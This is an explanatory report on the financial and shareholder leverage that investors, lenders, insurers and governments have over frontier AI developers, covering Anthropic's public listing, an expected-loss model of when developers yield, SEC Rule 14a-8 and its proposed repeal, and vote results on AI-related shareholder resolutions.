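# Investor, insurer and procurement leverage over frontier AI developers

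## Who pays for frontier AI, and when a funder can demand something

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. Training and running these models takes enormous computing power, and the developers pay for much of it with other people's money. Anyone who supplies that money, or insures the business that spends it, could in principle attach a condition, such as requiring an outside laboratory to test each new model before its release. Investors, insurers and government purchasers have all considered doing this, and campaigners have urged them to.

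Anthropic's finances are the easiest to see, because the company sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to publish its accounts. *Anthropic is public, now comes the hard part* (Phillips, 2026) put its spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, mostly for data centres and computing power, with about half due before the end of 2030. The company had about $200 billion in cash and short-term investments, so some $250 billion of what is due by then must come from sales or new funders. Sales are not yet high enough to cover it. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in nearly $17 billion and still made an operating loss of more than half a billion.

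### The five parties

Shareholders own the company. Each share gives its holder a claim on part of the company's profits and value, and normally one vote. Shareholders use their votes, usually at an annual meeting, to elect directors and vote on proposals. However, a shareholder's voting power may not match their stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US securities regulator before it first sells stock to the public, each ordinary Class A share has one vote. Class N shares, held mostly by business partners, have the same claim on money but no vote, and a single founders' share has 50.1% of the votes on general matters.

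A company receives money from a share only when it issues a new one. Anthropic (2026) reported that its public offering raised about $93.5 billion before fees, of which about $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing holders who sold shares. Later trades on the stock exchange move money only between investors, so a shareholder who threatens to sell is not threatening to take money from the company.

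Before it went public, Anthropic raised money privately from asset managers and from funds such as GIC, which invests Singapore's state reserves. OpenAI still raises money privately. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a public listing in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round*. In November, the company reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

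Lenders have no vote, but their contracts set the interest and sometimes other terms. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have borrowed around $500 billion since 2024 to build AI infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *AI borrowing binge rattles US markets* (2026), and investors now want higher returns for lending to them. The US Federal Reserve has begun to track the total. Its November 2026 report on financial stability found that borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt for advanced computing by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023, according to 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*. Such debt made up about 31% of investment-grade borrowing by non-financial companies, up from under 6%. Seven companies also have some $3 trillion of leases, contracts and guarantees that do not appear on their balance sheets as debt, as Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *The Fed's first close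 look at the AI buildout*.

Much of this credit reaches OpenAI and Anthropic indirectly. Banks and bondholders lend to cloud companies and data-centre builders, which then rent computing power to the developers. These lenders may have no contract with the developers, and so no obvious place to include a condition about how the developers test their models.

Insurers supply cover instead of funds. Under a liability policy, an insurer charges a premium and pays claims that other people bring against the policyholder, up to a limit. A developer without a policy would carry that risk itself, as developers already do for the worst cases. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers cannot gain leverage by threatening to withdraw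 cover for such incidents, because nobody sells it.

Commercial customers are numerous, and most account for a small share of a developer's revenue. Anthropic counted more than 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 over twelve months. A customer at that threshold spends about $25,000 a quarter, less than two millionths of the company's third-quarter revenue. Some customers are far larger, and a cloud company that resells a model to thousands of others may matter as much as a government.

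Governments buy AI models too, and they can set procurement conditions, which are requirements a supplier must meet to win or keep a government contract. These conditions bind only developers that want the contract, unlike laws, which apply whether or not a developer sells to the state.

The same organisation often has several of these roles. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares to seven companies, among them Google, Microsoft and the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. Google is therefore a rival of Anthropic, a supplier of its computing power and one of its owners. According to 樊, the Federal Reserve described a related pattern in the debt market. Chipmakers guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller companies pledge as security for loans, and often buy shares in the same companies, so money circulates between them. A funder in such an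 arrangement earns more when the developer spends more, so it would be surprising if it demanded that the developer slow down.

### Leverage, exit and voice

Two older distinctions, neither about AI, help to sort out what these parties can do. One comes from *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), a study by the political scientists Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink of international campaigns on human rights, the environment and violence against women. The campaigners had little power of their own and got results largely by persuading someone stronger to press the target. Keck and Sikkink called the pressure material leverage when it tied the issue to money or goods, as when human rights groups persuaded a government to cut off aid to an abusive regime. They used the term moral leverage for cases where campaigners publicized the target's conduct, hoping it would change to protect its reputation.

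Most AI safety groups are in the same position as those campaigners. They own few shares and buy little software, so to use material leverage they must first convince a pension fund, an insurer or a purchasing department. A tool that looks material can also turn out to exert only moral pressure. If a shareholder vote is advisory and the founders hold a majority of the votes, a large vote against management withholds no money. It may still embarrass the directors, which is sometimes enough to change their decision.

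The economist Albert Hirschman drew the other distinction in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), which is about what people do when a firm or organisation they deal with gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. For a funder, exit means selling the shares, refusing the loan, declining to insure or cancelling the contract. Voice means voting, writing letters and asking for meetings.

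Hirschman argued that voice carries more weight when the person complaining could plausibly leave. But if leaving is very easy, the people who care most about quality tend to go first, and those who remain are the least inclined to complain. An investor who sells every share in a developer over its safety record also gives up the right to attend and vote at shareholder meetings.

### When a developer gives way

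Whether any of this pressure changes a developer's conduct depends on what refusal would cost. A rough test needs three quantities. Let p be the chance that the funder carries out its threat if the developer refuses. Let L be the loss that remains after the developer has found a replacement for the funder. Let C be the cost of complying, which includes delayed sales and ground lost to competitors as well as direct spending. The developer gives way when

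p × L > C

with L and C in the same currency and over the same period. This is the ordinary comparison of an expected loss with a certain cost. It leaves out a good deal, for example that managers may resist a cheap demand because they fear that ten more will follow. (One can count that fear as part of C, if one can put a number on it.)

Suppose a bank pays a developer $500 million a year. It asks the developer to let an outside laboratory test every new model for four weeks before release, and threatens to cancel otherwise. Complying would cost the developer $100 million a year, mostly in sales lost during the wait. The developer thinks there is a 60% chance (p) that the bank would follow through. If the bank left, the developer could recover only $100 million by selling some of the freed computing capacity to others, so its net loss (L) would be $400 million. The expected loss from refusing,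 p × L, is therefore $240 million, which is more than the cost of complying, so the developer agrees to the tests.

If other customers were waiting for capacity, the developer could recover $450 million of the $500 million within the year. L would then fall to $50 million and p × L to $30 million, well below the $100 million that the tests would cost. The developer would refuse, even though the bank was just as large and determined and its request just as reasonable. With these numbers, the developer has a financial reason to refuse once it can replace more than two thirds of the lost revenue, because the remaining third of $500 million, multiplied by 0.6, is exactly $100 million.

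The size of a funder's contribution is a poor guide to its power. Suppose a bank refuses to lend a developer $10 billion, but another bank will lend it for a quarter of a percentage point more. The refusal costs the developer only $25 million a year. The threat becomes serious when the other lenders would refuse too. Funders who act together can therefore have far more leverage than the sum of what each has alone, because the developer can no longer replace one with another. Lenders now want higher returns from the large technology companies, which can't escape this cost by changing banks. But a higher interest rate doesn't require the borrower to change its conduct. It would become leverage if lenders offered to lower it in exchange for such a change.

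Replacing a funder also takes time, so L depends on when the funder makes its threat. A developer that must close a funding round within weeks has little chance to look elsewhere, while one with $200 billion in hand can wait. Phillips made the same point about Anthropic after its listing, saying the cash should give it some time. An investor is therefore usually strongest just before it pays. A private investor in OpenAI can still negotiate terms then, but someone who buys a few Anthropic shares on the exchange cannot, and the company already has the money.

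The other factor in the product, p, depends largely on how much carrying out the threat would hurt whoever makes it. A customer that has built its internal systems around one model would need months of work to switch. A chipmaker that stopped supplying a developer would lose a large buyer and mark down its own shares in that buyer. The largest US banks have nearly $1 trillion at stake in technology companies, data-centre developers and others involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). That exposure gives the banks a strong interest in whether developers are well run, but an equally strong interest in not starting a panic, and developers can work that out too.

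Moral leverage counts in this test only when shame leads to a loss, for example when customers or staff leave after bad publicity. The test does not cover directors who change course simply because they think the critics are right, so a refusal to yield to financial pressure is not proof that persuasion would also fail.

### What the test leaves open

A developer can give way and still change very little, because the test takes no account of what the funder asked for. A company can meet the demand "Take safety seriously" with a press release. C is then close to zero and almost any threat exceeds it, but the funder gets only a statement. "Publish the outside laboratory's findings at least two weeks before each release" is harder to meet, and anyone can see whether the developer has done it.

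A vague demand also weakens the threat. The example has so far assumed that the bank stays if the developer complies. Suppose instead that the bank cannot tell whether the tests took place, and that there is a 40% chance it will leave even if they did. Compliance then lowers the chance of losing the bank only from 60% to 40%. In the first version of the example, with L at $400 million, the tests now save the developer an expected $80 million and cost it $100 million. The developer refuses, although the bank is as important to it as before and just as likely to leave if it refuses. A funder therefore needs a demand that it can check, and the developer must believe that it will check.

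The condition p × L > C applies to demands for less safety as well as for more. A customer annoyed by a model's refusals can threaten to leave over them, and shareholders who want profits sooner can press for a shorter testing period. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. This gives its directors a legal ground for resisting such pressure, but it does not replace the revenue lost if they do. Governments can also push for less safety, as the US Department of War did in 2026 when Anthropic would not let it use Claude for every lawful purpose.

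Adding a safeguard usually takes time and money, whereas dropping one may save both, at least until something goes wrong. C may therefore often be lower for a demand to loosen safeguards than for a demand to tighten them, in which case a funder who wants less caution needs a smaller threat to get it. But loosening could be more expensive for a developer whose customers pay for reliability or whose researchers would resign over a weaker policy.

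## How a shareholder resolution reaches the ballot

The cheapest formal way for an investor to press a listed US company for change is a shareholder resolution, a proposal that a shareholder puts to a vote at the annual meeting. Few shareholders attend. Most vote by proxy, returning a card that authorises someone at the meeting, usually a company official, to vote their shares as instructed. The company sends out the card with a proxy statement, which describes the items on the ballot. A proposal that appears in neither has very little chance of passing, because most shareholders will have voted before anyone presents it.

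The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies since 1942 to print qualifying shareholder proposals in their proxy materials. The current version of this requirement, Rule 14a-8, applies to listed companies such as Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, but does not help a small investor in OpenAI, which is not listed.

### From the letter to the proxy statement

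The SEC's *Shareholder proposals* requires a shareholder to have held $2,000 of the company's shares for three years, $15,000 for two years or $25,000 for one. Someone who bought Anthropic's Class A shares in its public offering therefore can't file before November 2027. Shareholders must also promise to keep their shares until the meeting, and they can't pool them with someone else's to reach a threshold. Only shares that carry a vote on the proposal count, so holders of Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares can't use them to file.

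The proposal and its supporting argument together may not exceed 500 words. Each person may submit only one proposal per meeting and must offer the company times to discuss it that fall 10 to 30 days after submission.

Suppose a company released its last proxy statement on 10 April 2026 and plans to file the next on 10 April 2027. Shareholders' proposals must arrive by 11 December 2026, 120 days before the anniversary of the last release. The company then has 14 days to point out any correctable defect, such as missing proof of ownership, and the shareholder has another 14 days to correct it. If the company wants to leave the proposal out, it must send the SEC its reasons by 20 January, 80 days before it files the proxy statement. If it prints the proposal, it may also print a rebuttal, but it must show this to the shareholder by 11 March, 30 days before filing. The shareholder or a representative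 must then present the proposal at the meeting. If neither turns up and they have no good excuse, the company may refuse the shareholder's proposals for the next two calendar years.

### What a company may leave out

The rule lets a company exclude a proposal on any of 13 substantive grounds, but the company has to show that the ground applies. It may drop a proposal that pursues a personal grievance, contains materially false statements, duplicates another proposal or asks for something the company has already substantially done. The ground that matters most for AI covers any proposal on the company's "ordinary business operations".

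The SEC added the ordinary business exclusion in 1954. Shareholders don't manage a company, and a ballot is a poor way to choose suppliers or set prices. But deciding when to release a model is also ordinary business for an AI developer, so a broad reading would exclude nearly everything a safety campaigner might ask. In 1970, a federal appeals court heard a case about a shareholder request that Dow Chemical stop making napalm. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026), a history and primer for the US Congress, the court feared that companies could exclude practically any proposal as either too specific or too general. In 1976, the SEC advised that companies generally could not use the exclusion against proposals with significant policy implications.

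The line has moved several times since. In 1992, SEC staff let the restaurant chain Cracker Barrel exclude a proposal asking for a policy against discrimination based on sexual orientation, and announced that companies could exclude all proposals about their general workforce. The SEC reversed this in 1998. A 2021 staff bulletin again made exclusion harder. According to Proxy Preview's *2025 Update on SEC Rules for Shareholder Proposals* (2025), business groups objected that under the bulletin an issue no longer had to be significant to the company receiving the proposal, and in 2023 and 2024 the staff became stricter about proposals that "micromanage" companies.

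The ban on micromanagement is a problem for AI campaigners because their most forceful demands are specific and checkable. A company's lawyers would call a demand such as "Delay each model until an outside laboratory has tested it for four weeks" micromanagement. A request for a report on how the board oversees AI risks is more likely to reach the ballot, but the company can satisfy it with a few pages of general prose.

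Until late 2025, SEC staff informally settled most disputes over whether a company could exclude a proposal. The company would ask for a no-action letter, in which the staff said they would not recommend enforcement if it omitted the proposal. The letter was not binding, and a company could go ahead without one. Microsoft did so in October 2025, during a government shutdown, when it left out a proposal from the investor John Chevedden, saying it had arrived late. Chevedden said it was on time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan*. Most companies preferred to wait for the letter because the SEC could take action against them if they omitted a proposal improperly.

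### Why an advisory vote can still matter

Most resolutions ask the board to act rather than order it to. State corporate law puts the board in charge of managing the company, so a binding instruction from shareholders is often improper, and the company may exclude it. Under a note in the rule, the SEC presumes that a recommendation is proper. Proposals to amend the bylaws, the company's internal rules, are the main exception and can be binding. Otherwise, the board may legally ignore a resolution even if every shareholder voted for it.

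Boards have often acted on large votes. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of proposals that won majorities between 1997 and 2004, which found that the share companies put into effect nearly doubled after 2002, to more than 40%. Pension funds had begun to campaign against directors who ignored such votes, and director elections are binding. This threat is much weaker where founders alone can re-elect the board. Most proposals in the study also concerned governance, such as removing takeover defences, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how a board would respond to a request to test AI models.

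Proposals that won few votes have sometimes preceded changes too. In 1970, activists got two proposals on social responsibility onto the ballot at General Motors, and each won less than 3% of the vote. Within months the company had appointed its first African American director and set up board committees on environmental and social conduct. The timing suggests that the campaign helped, although its publicity may have mattered more than the votes. In Keck and Sikkink's terms, the activists used moral leverage, and the ballot was a way to get attention.

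Campaigners often need several years to build support, but the rule limits repeat proposals. If shareholders have voted on much the same subject in the past five years, the company may exclude a new proposal when the latest vote was within the past three years and support fell below a minimum. The minimum is 5% of votes cast if shareholders have voted on the subject once in those five years, 15% if twice and 25% if three or more times.

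These percentages are harder to reach where insiders hold many votes. If Anthropic's founders cast their 50.1% against a resolution and every other shareholder voted, the resolution would need about 10% of the other votes to qualify for a second attempt, 30% for a third and half for a fourth. A resolution could therefore win 45% of the other votes on its third attempt, and the company could still exclude it the next year.

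### How the SEC's staff withdrew

In February 2025, SEC staff replaced the 2021 bulletin with a stricter one. A resolution could now avoid the ordinary-business exclusion only if its issue was significant to the particular company, not just to society at large. The change probably hurts AI resolutions less at a developer than at a supermarket chain, because a developer can hardly argue that AI is marginal to its business.

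The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, went further in a speech that October, suggesting that advisory proposals might be improper under the law of Delaware, where about 65% of S&P 500 companies were incorporated in 2024. He had "high confidence" that the SEC's staff would let a company exclude such a proposal if it submitted a lawyer's opinion that the proposal was improper under Delaware law.

On 17 November 2025 the staff stopped reviewing almost all other exclusion requests for the season ending in September 2026. The SEC (2025) cited the backlog from the government shutdown and the guidance already available. A company could still get a letter of no objection by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for exclusion, but the staff did not examine the grounds. The staff kept reviewing requests based on state law, the kind Atkins had invited. No company sent one all season, according to the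 SEC's *Updated Statement Regarding the Division of Corporation Finance’s Role* (2026).

Amazon's ballots give some idea of the effect. In 2025, four proposals that the company had contested still reached a vote. In 2026 it sought to exclude seven, and none of them reached the ballot. The four reached a vote in the spring of 2025, after the stricter bulletin came out, so the end of staff review probably explains more of the difference than the bulletin does. But the proposals differed between the two years, and the staff might have sided with Amazon on some of the seven if they had reviewed them.

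The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents pension funds and other large investors, asked for a reversal by the end of the season in its *Letter to the SEC Regarding Rule 14a-8 Proposals* (2026). Instead, on 14 August 2026, SEC staff stopped answering exclusion requests of any kind, including those that rested on a company's own declaration. Companies must still notify the SEC when they leave a proposal out, but the SEC will not tell them whether the exclusion is allowed.

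A shareholder who thinks an exclusion is unlawful can still sue. In 1993 a federal court ordered Walmart to print a proposal on equal employment opportunity that the company had wanted to omit. But a lawsuit would usually cost a shareholder who qualified with $2,000 of stock far more than the shares are worth. Large pension funds and well-funded campaign groups can afford to sue, so the loss of staff review mostly affects small filers.

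### The proposal to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8. Its main argument is now that the authority Congress gave it in 1934 to regulate how companies and others solicit proxies does not include deciding which subjects shareholders may vote on. The SEC reasons that this question belongs to the states unless Congress provides otherwise. Atkins (2026), in *Statement on Proposals to Rescind Rule 14a-8*, added that adjusting the thresholds or clarifying "ordinary business" would not fix the problem, because the SEC would still be making judgements that belong to state law.

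The history supports both sides. When the SEC created the rule, it justified it as a disclosure requirement, reasoning that a company misled its investors if it knew a shareholder would raise an issue at the meeting and left that out of the proxy statement. In 1947, a federal appeals court upheld the SEC's authority to issue the rule. But in 1990, another appeals court struck down an SEC rule on shareholders' voting rights because it regulated the substance of corporate governance instead of disclosure. The outcome of a challenge to Rule 14a-8 would therefore depend largely on which of the two a court decided it regulates. The Congressional Research Service finds that the rule doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it gives investors notice of what will be raised at the meeting but also contains eligibility tests and exclusions that have no basis in state law.

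The SEC also gave policy reasons that would apply even if it had the authority. In its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), it argues that the rule has strayed from its original purpose and has discouraged states from writing their own laws.

The SEC estimated that rescission would save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, which implies about 800 proposals. It put no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a set of talking points against rescission, collects evidence that investors submitted on what the SEC had left out. One study, by Cuñat, Giné and Guadalupe, found that share prices rose 1.3% more than market movements would explain when a governance proposal passed. An SEC staff study found a gain of about half a percentage point when companies faced proposals to let shareholders nominate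 directors on the company's ballot.

These findings support the complaint that the SEC counted only one side. They are weaker evidence for resolutions on AI, because they concern shareholders' own rights rather than product safety. However, $49,000 is trivial for a frontier developer. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue equals about that much every 23 seconds. A resolution would be worth the cost even if it had only a tiny chance of preventing a serious loss.

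The same release would amend Rule 14a-4, which controls what management can do with the proxies it collects. At present, if a shareholder gives the company timely notice of a proposal and pays to solicit enough other holders, management cannot use its discretion to vote the proxies it holds on that proposal. WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Rescission of Shareholder Proposal Rule and Other Proxy Modernization Amendments* (2026) explains that the amendment would let management do so. The company would have to describe the proposal briefly, disclose how it intended to vote, and include a box on the proxy card for shareholders to withhold that authority, though one box could cover every omitted proposal.

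Suppose shareholders return management's card for 100 million shares, and the owners of 30 million of these favour a proposal that the company has left off. If the owners of only 10 million of those 30 million shares tick the box, management can vote the other 90 million shares against the proposal, including 20 million whose owners favour it. The 10 million shares it cannot vote do not count in favour unless their owners vote them some other way. The default matters a great deal, and the SEC's release discusses reversing it, or requiring a separate box for each proposal, as alternatives.

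A companion proposal would end notices of exempt solicitation, which large investors must file when they write to other shareholders about a vote without asking for their proxies. Smaller investors used to file them voluntarily, but SEC staff began objecting in January 2026, citing abuses. The notices put an investor's argument in the SEC's database, where other shareholders can find it, so ending them would make it harder to campaign for whatever resolutions remained.

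Public comments closed on 20 November. At the start of December, the SEC had not taken a final vote and Rule 14a-8 was still in force, though McRitchie warned that a vote could come before the 2027 season of annual meetings. Vacancies on the commission need not delay the vote, because a new procedural rule allows a single commissioner to act as the full SEC (McRitchie, 2026, *SEC Quorum Rule*). Experts consulted for *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) said litigation could then pause a rescission. Investors have to prepare resolutions for 2027 without knowing whether the rule will still exist when companies print their ballots. McRitchie wants the SEC to let proposals already submitted proceed under the current rule.

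### What would replace it

Without Rule 14a-8, state law would decide whether a company must print a shareholder's proposal. Where state law leaves the matter to companies, their charters and bylaws would decide, and boards can often change bylaws without a shareholder vote. Atkins welcomes competition between states as a source of better rules, but states also compete for companies, and the managers who choose where to incorporate may prefer fewer resolutions. Some market participants told Webb and Gambetta they feared a "race to bottom". Texas already lets listed companies require a filer to hold either $1 million of stock, which is 500 times the lowest federal threshold, or 3% of the voting shares.

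In 1982, the SEC sought comment on a related idea that would have let each company write its own procedure, subject to shareholder approval and federal minimum standards. Few commenters supported it, and many expected a confusing patchwork of procedures. The 2026 plan includes neither shareholder approval nor federal minimum standards.

A company can still choose to keep accepting proposals. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group that files many resolutions, has asked several companies to promise this. Microsoft reportedly did, according to the headline *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) reports that the group won the promise in a settlement and filed the same request at Procter & Gamble and Oracle. Mr. CorpGov relied on the group's own announcement, not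 a document from Microsoft, so the promise is unconfirmed. Even if it is real, it would expire after 2027 and bind no other company.

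## What resolutions on AI asked for and obtained

The first shareholder proposal on AI, in 2019, concerned the human rights risks of Amazon's facial recognition software, according to Board Agenda's *US shareholder proposals highlight AI fears* (2024). Shareholders of Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have since voted on many more. None has won a majority, and nearly all asked for a report rather than a change in what the company builds or sells.

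### The demands

Arjuna Capital, an activist investment firm, led an early campaign over the risk that generative AI would create and spread false information. In December 2023 it asked Microsoft to report on that risk and on what the company would do about it. The resolution won 21% of the vote, according to *Generative AI is in the crosshairs at Meta and Alphabet annual meetings* (Goldman, 2024). A similar resolution at Meta in May 2024 won about 17%, according to ESG Investor's *AI Proposals Ask Tech Giants to go “Beyond Platitudes”*. Meta's board had told shareholders that its existing work on misinformation made the report unnecessary.

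Vancity Investment Management, a Canadian fund manager, filed a resolution on the subject at Alphabet in 2026, and it won 9.3% of the vote. The supporting statement, which appears on the website of ICCR, a coalition of mostly faith-based investors, cites Google's removal of its Gemma model from a developer platform in October 2025. Google removed the model after a US senator alleged that it had invented criminal accusations about her. The resolution asked for much less than the removal of a model.

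The National Legal and Policy Center, the conservative group that wants companies to keep accepting proposals, has concentrated on training data. It asked Meta and Alphabet to report on the risks of using other people's data improperly to develop AI. Support hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet. A nearly identical request received 36.2% at Microsoft in December 2024, according to PRI's *Report on AI Data Sourcing Accountability*, an entry in an investor network's database of resolutions. Deccan Herald's opinion article *Alphabet’s AI critics are asking the wrong questions* objected that the group wanted Alphabet to commission the report itself, with no independent researcher or regulator involved. The objection is fair because Alphabet could publish such a report without changing what data it uses.

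Other investors want to know what governments do with the AI and cloud services they buy. In 2026, more than 40 investors backed a resolution asking Alphabet to report on how gaps in its oversight could lead to surveillance, censorship or targeting. They wanted to know whether Google can see how a government uses its technology, and whether it would step in if it found misuse. *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group managed $1.15 trillion but held only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares. That is about 0.05% of the company. Norway's sovereign wealth fund also announced its support. The Anti-Defamation League and the investment adviser JLens urged shareholders to vote against the resolution, saying it singled out Israel by citing Google's $1.2 billion cloud contract with the Israeli government. The resolution won 6% of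 the vote.

Environmental and faith-based investors asked Amazon, Meta and Alphabet in 2026 to explain how they would meet their climate commitments while AI's demand for electricity grows. Kelly Poole of As You Sow, one of the filers, said in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (Raimonde, 2026) that the companies should ensure nobody builds new fossil fuel plants to power their data centres, but the resolution did not ask for this. It won 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, 7.4% at Alphabet and 6.9% at Meta. A separate request at Alphabet for a report on AI's use of water got 1.5%.

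An early campaign by the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of US trade unions, won the highest votes. In February 2024 the federation's index funds asked Apple to disclose its ethical guidelines for adopting AI, as *Apple investors reject call for ethics transparency on company’s AI use* (2024) reported. The resolution received 37.5% of the vote, and one asking Netflix to report on its use of AI received 43.3%. Later proposals about workers did worse. In 2026 Walmart's shareholders rejected one asking how the company measures AI's effects on jobs, pay and training, according to Telecom Live's *Walmart shareholders reject proposal requiring the company to explain how it measures*. At Amazon, a proposal for a worker-oriented advisory council on AI received almost no votes.

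Some filers want to change who supervises AI. In 2025 the activist investor Tulipshare asked Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, for a committee of independent directors on AI risks, according to The Star's *Berkshire shareholder calls for AI oversight panel* (2025). A Canadian church pension plan asked Alphabet in 2026 to make its audit committee formally responsible for AI and won 3.7% of the vote. Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors how to vote, suggests in *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) that shareholders hesitate to overrule a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible remedy, and that Alphabet's shareholders may also have worried about overloading the audit committee.

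### Nothing on catastrophic risk

None of these resolutions addressed catastrophic risk, loss of control (people becoming unable to correct or shut down an AI system) or limits on developing more capable models. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025* lists the subjects investors raised in those years, from child safety and targeted advertising to water and weapons. None of the three appears in that list, or among the shareholder proposals on Microsoft's ballot in December 2025 or Meta's and Alphabet's in 2026.

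The closest is probably a December 2024 request for Microsoft to report on the risks of developing military weapons, though it concerned products for armies. Glass Lewis (2024) advised investors to support it, but it failed, according to a copy of Microsoft's filing (CapEdge, *Item 5.07. Submission of Matters to a Vote of Security Holders*). In 2023, Novoselic complained about a "rush to market" without guardrails, but the resolution he presented asked for a report on misinformation, which Microsoft could have produced without delaying anything.

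The ban on micromanagement could explain why nobody has put a four-week testing period to a vote. It doesn't explain why shareholders haven't voted on a request for a report on how a board prepares for loss of control, since that would look much like the requests that did reach the ballot. The usual filers (unions, religious orders, climate groups and conservative campaigners) may have other priorities. Someone may also have filed such a proposal and withdrawn it, or a company may have excluded it, and in either case it wouldn't appear on the ballot. Whatever the reason, the votes so far provide little evidence of how investors would respond to one.

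### Support among outside shareholders

The totals at Alphabet and Meta understate what ordinary investors think, because the founders hold most of the votes. Outside shareholders are everyone else. Suppose that every shareholder votes and the founders vote against. Let s be the proposal's share of all votes and f the founders' share. All the support must then come from the outside shareholders, who hold 1 − f of the votes, so the proportion of them in favour is

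s / (1 − f)

In 2026 shareholders at Alphabet and Meta proposed giving every share one vote. According to Glass Lewis, the proposal won 31.2% at Alphabet, where the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin had 52.9% of the votes, and 26.5% at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg had 60.8%. Support among the other shareholders was therefore 66% at Alphabet (31.2 / 47.1) and 68% at Meta (26.5 / 39.2).

Not everyone votes, though, and most of those who don't are outsiders. Let t be the share of all possible votes that shareholders actually cast for or against the proposal. Supporters cast s × t of all possible votes and outsiders cast t − f, so outside support among those who voted is

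s × t / (t − f)

When t is 100%, this matches the first formula. A lower t gives a higher result because the founders' votes then make up more of the opposition.

Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which gives the official count, reports that 92.2% of the voting power was present in person or by proxy. That includes shares whose brokers could not vote on shareholder proposals because their clients had given no instructions. Excluding those shares and abstentions, turnout was about 88% at Meta. It was about 87% at Alphabet, based on the figures in SEC API's *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a data company that has no connection with the regulator.

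| 2026 proposal | Total support | Outside support, full turnout | Outside support, actual turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One share, one vote: Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% | 79% |
| One share, one vote: Meta | 26.5% | 68% | 85% |
| Training data: Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% | 31% |
| Training data: Meta | 10.2% | 26% | 33% |

The totals match the companies' filings, apart from small differences in rounding and in whether abstentions count. *Meta AGM Results*, by Mr. CorpGov, subtracts Zuckerberg's votes directly and also gets 85% and 33% for Meta. SEC API has a much higher figure for one share, one vote at Alphabet, 96%, because it assumes that every holder of the ten-vote Class B shares voted against. But people other than Page and Brin hold Class B shares worth about 6% of the company's votes, and if some of them didn't vote or voted in favour, 96% is too high.

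Most outside shareholders want equal voting rights. Support among them was 58% at Alphabet and 60% at Meta, even when those who did not vote are counted as opponents. The founders' votes defeated proposals that would otherwise have passed.

The AI proposals are different, because about two thirds of the outside votes went against even the more popular ones. The request on training data would have failed at both companies even if the founders' votes had been excluded. Founder control does, however, explain differences in support between companies. The climate resolution seemed far more popular at Amazon, where no founder has a majority, than at Alphabet or Meta. But at actual turnout, outside support for it was about 19% at Alphabet and 22% at Meta, compared with total support of 18.4% at Amazon.

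Founders' votes also make it harder to refile a proposal. The next table shows how much outside support a proposal needs to meet each minimum at the two companies.

| Votes on the subject in five years | Minimum total support | Alphabet, full turnout | Alphabet, 2026 turnout | Meta, full turnout | Meta, 2026 turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 11% | 13% | 13% | 16% |
| Two | 15% | 32% | 38% | 38% | 48% |
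| Three or more | 25% | 53% | 64% | 64% | 81% |

Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta have now voted on training data at least twice, and support was below 15% each time. If Rule 14a-8 stays in force, both companies can therefore leave the proposal off their 2027 ballots. SEC API says the proposal can return at Alphabet, but appears to apply the 15% minimum only after a third vote. At Meta, a filer would need almost half of the outside votes to secure a third attempt and about four fifths to secure a fourth.

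### Why average support fell

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis. Both the proposals and the companies that received them changed from year to year, so the decline does not necessarily mean that investors are losing interest in AI risks.

The most recent fall in average support seems to come largely from a change in which proposals were filed. The ten AI proposals from 2026 with published results averaged 7.6%, which suggests that they are the ones Glass Lewis counted. Two, the workers' council at Amazon and the water report at Alphabet, won 1.5% or less. The other eight averaged 9.3%, close to the 2025 figure. Proposals that investors filed in both years lost little support. The climate resolution at Amazon slipped from 20.1% to 18.4%, and results for the training data proposals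 barely changed.

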